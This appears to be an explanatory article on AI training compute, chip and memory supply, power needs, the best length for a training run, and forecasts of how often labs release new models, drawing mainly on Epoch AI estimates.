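With the start of 2027 only weeks away, published estimates put just three models above 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are on an Epoch AI list that ends in mid-2025. The third is Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well short of even the conservative scenario.

The true number is probably much higher, since the leading labs seldom publish their training compute. Under the assumptions above, a 10^26 run takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Any of them could have trained such a model with less than 5% of its computing power. If each had trained two, the total would be 10. Nobody outside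 the labs can say whether the true number is nearer 10 or 30.

The projection is also a poor guide to launches, because Epoch AI leaves out post-trained versions, which are too numerous to track. In the median scenario, the total rises from 10 to 30 during 2026, or one new model every 18 days. The seven labs that Segreto follows together released a flagship every eight days in the first half of the year, so even if the forecast were exactly right, new training runs of this size would explain fewer than half of those releases.

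### How fast the supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but this may only be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. The computing power of shipments of Google's own chips, which Broadcom helps to make, doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

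The table compares growth rates from several of Epoch AI's studies. They cover slightly different periods.

| What is growing | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Demand for tokens (a rough estimate) | about 10 times |
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4 times |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | about 3.3 times |
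| The world's AI computing capacity | 2.6 times |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |

Training runs have grown about twice as fast as the world's supply of computing. Labs did this partly by training for longer and partly by using a larger share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their computing grew fourfold a year while the world's total tripled each year, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world's total grew only 2.6 times a year, as it has lately, they would reach that share in a little over three years.

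After that, the top labs couldn't grow faster than the supply of chips. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. There would be no sudden stop, though, since new chips would still arrive and labs could keep training models with the ones they have.

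### Power and memory

Electricity looks less likely than chips to stop the next few releases. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

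Power matters more over several years. Epoch AI checked its projection by working out how much electricity all the predicted training runs would need. Early drafts required too much, so it lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster in 2030 by a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The median scenario still needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, about as much as the highest forecast of total AI demand that Epoch AI found. The figure of 528 models therefore assumes a power supply that few people expect.

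Memory chips are already scarce. The market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's December 2026 article *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

AI needs so much memory because chips must read all of a model's parameters, plus a stored record of each user's conversation, at every step of writing an answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, whose trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so it can read all the parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds. Hundreds of users can share that reading, but each has a separate conversation record, which grows with the length of the conversation.

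Long conversations therefore take a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens. For requests of 128,000 tokens, typical of agents working through large amounts of code, the same chips could generate only 500 million a second.

Demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. The demand figures are rough because they come partly from Google's token counts and mix cheap models with expensive ones. Newer chips have since increased the capacity to run agents 4.6-fold in a year, but that is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

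A shortage doesn't necessarily mean fewer releases. Epoch AI expects it to raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones, which would give labs a reason to release more small models.

### Three uses for the same chips

A lab has to divide its chips between serving customers, running experiments and training the next model. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and half for serving users. In 2024 research and training took the larger share.

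The run that produces a finished model takes only a minority of the research half of a lab's compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases this finding on documents that MiniMax and Zhipu published when they listed their shares. Much of the rest goes to small-scale experiments, generating training data and training models that the lab never releases. Cutting back on experiments would free chips for a bigger final run, but the lab would then know less about which methods to use in it.

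If OpenAI had kept to its old pattern at the start of 2025, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips and that the run would have used around half of them for three months. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips for its users and experiments. Only xAI's Colossus was thought to be large enough to hold the run on one site, and splitting it over several sites would have been less efficient.

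OpenAI could have waited about a year for more chips, but competitors were releasing new models. It instead built GPT-5 with less pre-training than GPT-4.5 and relied more on reinforcement learning. The chip shortage therefore delayed a bigger base model but not the launch.

By the end of 2025 the same 250,000 chips would have been about a seventh of OpenAI's total. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. You's forecast put the next run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027.

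### Why nine months is long enough

Labs have also made training runs bigger by running them for longer. Among 38 large language models released since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI. But past a certain length, a lab does better to start the run later.

The reason is that a run is more or less stuck with the methods and chips it starts with, while both keep improving. By Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms improve about 3 times a year and the computing a dollar buys about 1.35 times, which together make training 3 × 1.35 ≈ 4.05 times as effective each year. Suppose a lab wants a model ready by a fixed date and starts T years before it. In the simplest version of the argument, the value of the run is

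T × 4.05^(−T)

A longer run does more work, but it starts earlier and so uses worse methods. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Epoch AI also puts the limit on training time at 8.6 months, with a range from 6 to 14. If training time keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

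The table suggests that many labs will stop well before then. A six-month run gets nearly all the benefit, and the lab can sell the model almost three months sooner. Even a three-month run gets two-thirds of it. Epoch AI's projection of model counts also allows for shorter runs. At the low end of its range, the largest runs stay at about 100 days because labs are under pressure to release better models often.

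The best length for a training run also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the formula would give 5.7 months. So if AI researchers find better algorithms faster, labs should train base models for less time and replace them more often.

Once training runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only by adding chips. Compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, so growth would slow to about 3.6 times a year. Labs could make up the difference by building clusters faster or linking several sites for one run. Engineers can probably also add new chips to a run that has already started.

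Longer runs also mean fewer base models. A lab that puts its whole training cluster into one run at a time can finish about 3.7 runs a year if each lasts 100 days, but only 1.4 if each lasts 8.6 months. The lab could train several models at once, but each would have fewer chips.

Post-trained releases are much less exposed to this limit, because a lab can keep updating the same base while it trains the next one. OpenAI reworked GPT-6.1 Astra into GPT-6.2 Astra in about a month. At that pace, a lab could release eight updates during one 8.6-month pre-training run. But post-training also needs chips, and its cost has been growing fast. According to Transformer, that cost had become comparable to the cost of pre-training by late 2025, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted that it could keep growing at the same rate for much more than another year.

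### Will there be a new model every day?

In September 2026 Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, reposted the chart showing that OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from releasing a major model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days. Mostaque wrote that at this rate there would be one a day by early 2027, according to ifeng.

The chart doesn't support that date. The interval shrank about fourfold in three years, so it halved every year and a half. Going from 18 days to one takes a little over four more halvings, so the same trend would reach one a day in about 2032.

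Two labs releasing a model a day between them would each need a new one every two days. If each update takes a month of post-training, each lab would need 15 updates under way at any time, with people to check every one. Spreading the work over more labs is easier. Forty labs that each release a model every 40 days would produce one a day, and the nine companies that Nikkei tracks already average one every 44 days. But there aren't yet 40 labs working at that speed. OpenRouter offered general-purpose models from 33 developers in November, and many of those developers release far less often.

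The answer also depends on what counts as a model. If small models and image generators count, Chinese and American labs were already releasing nearly one a day in September. Mostaque's prediction could then come true within weeks, with little change in what the labs are doing.

Segreto extends the trend in flagship releases from seven labs. The average interval between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in early 2026, and halving it every year gives 4 days in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 1 in 2029. At one release a day, each lab would need a new flagship every week. Segreto is sceptical of this result and also calculates when single labs would reach daily releases. Anthropic would do so in about 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. Google would do so in 2029 if it repeated its fastest year, but never if it kept to its 2026 pace, because the gaps between its releases had widened.

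Part of the past fall can't happen again. Segreto points out that labs stopped saving their improvements for one big yearly launch and began releasing them in small pieces. A lab can make that switch only once. Some of the fall also came from more labs joining the count.

The forecast also depends heavily on the years used. The interval on Baykar's list of ten labs fell by more than 60% between 2023 and 2024, but by only about 9% between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. It would reach one day in late 2027 at the earlier rate, or in about 2037 at the latest rate.

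A curve fitted to a few yearly averages also has no limit. If Segreto's interval kept halving after 2029, labs would release a flagship every 12 hours in 2030 and every 45 minutes in 2034. Each halving doubles the number of models to train, test and sell, and the past intervals don't show whether labs will have the chips, staff or customers for them.

Producing a base model the size of Grok 4 every day would mean about 100 training runs in progress at once, if each lasted 100 days. On the assumptions used earlier, each run would need around 146,000 H100s, so all 100 would need about 15 million. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. That total has grown a good deal since, but labs also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

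A leading lab could update a model every day with the chips it has. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into its two reasoning models. Repeating that every day would keep about 6,100 chips busy, less than half of 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if each update took 20 times as many chip-hours, daily updates would use less than 10% of OpenAI's chips.
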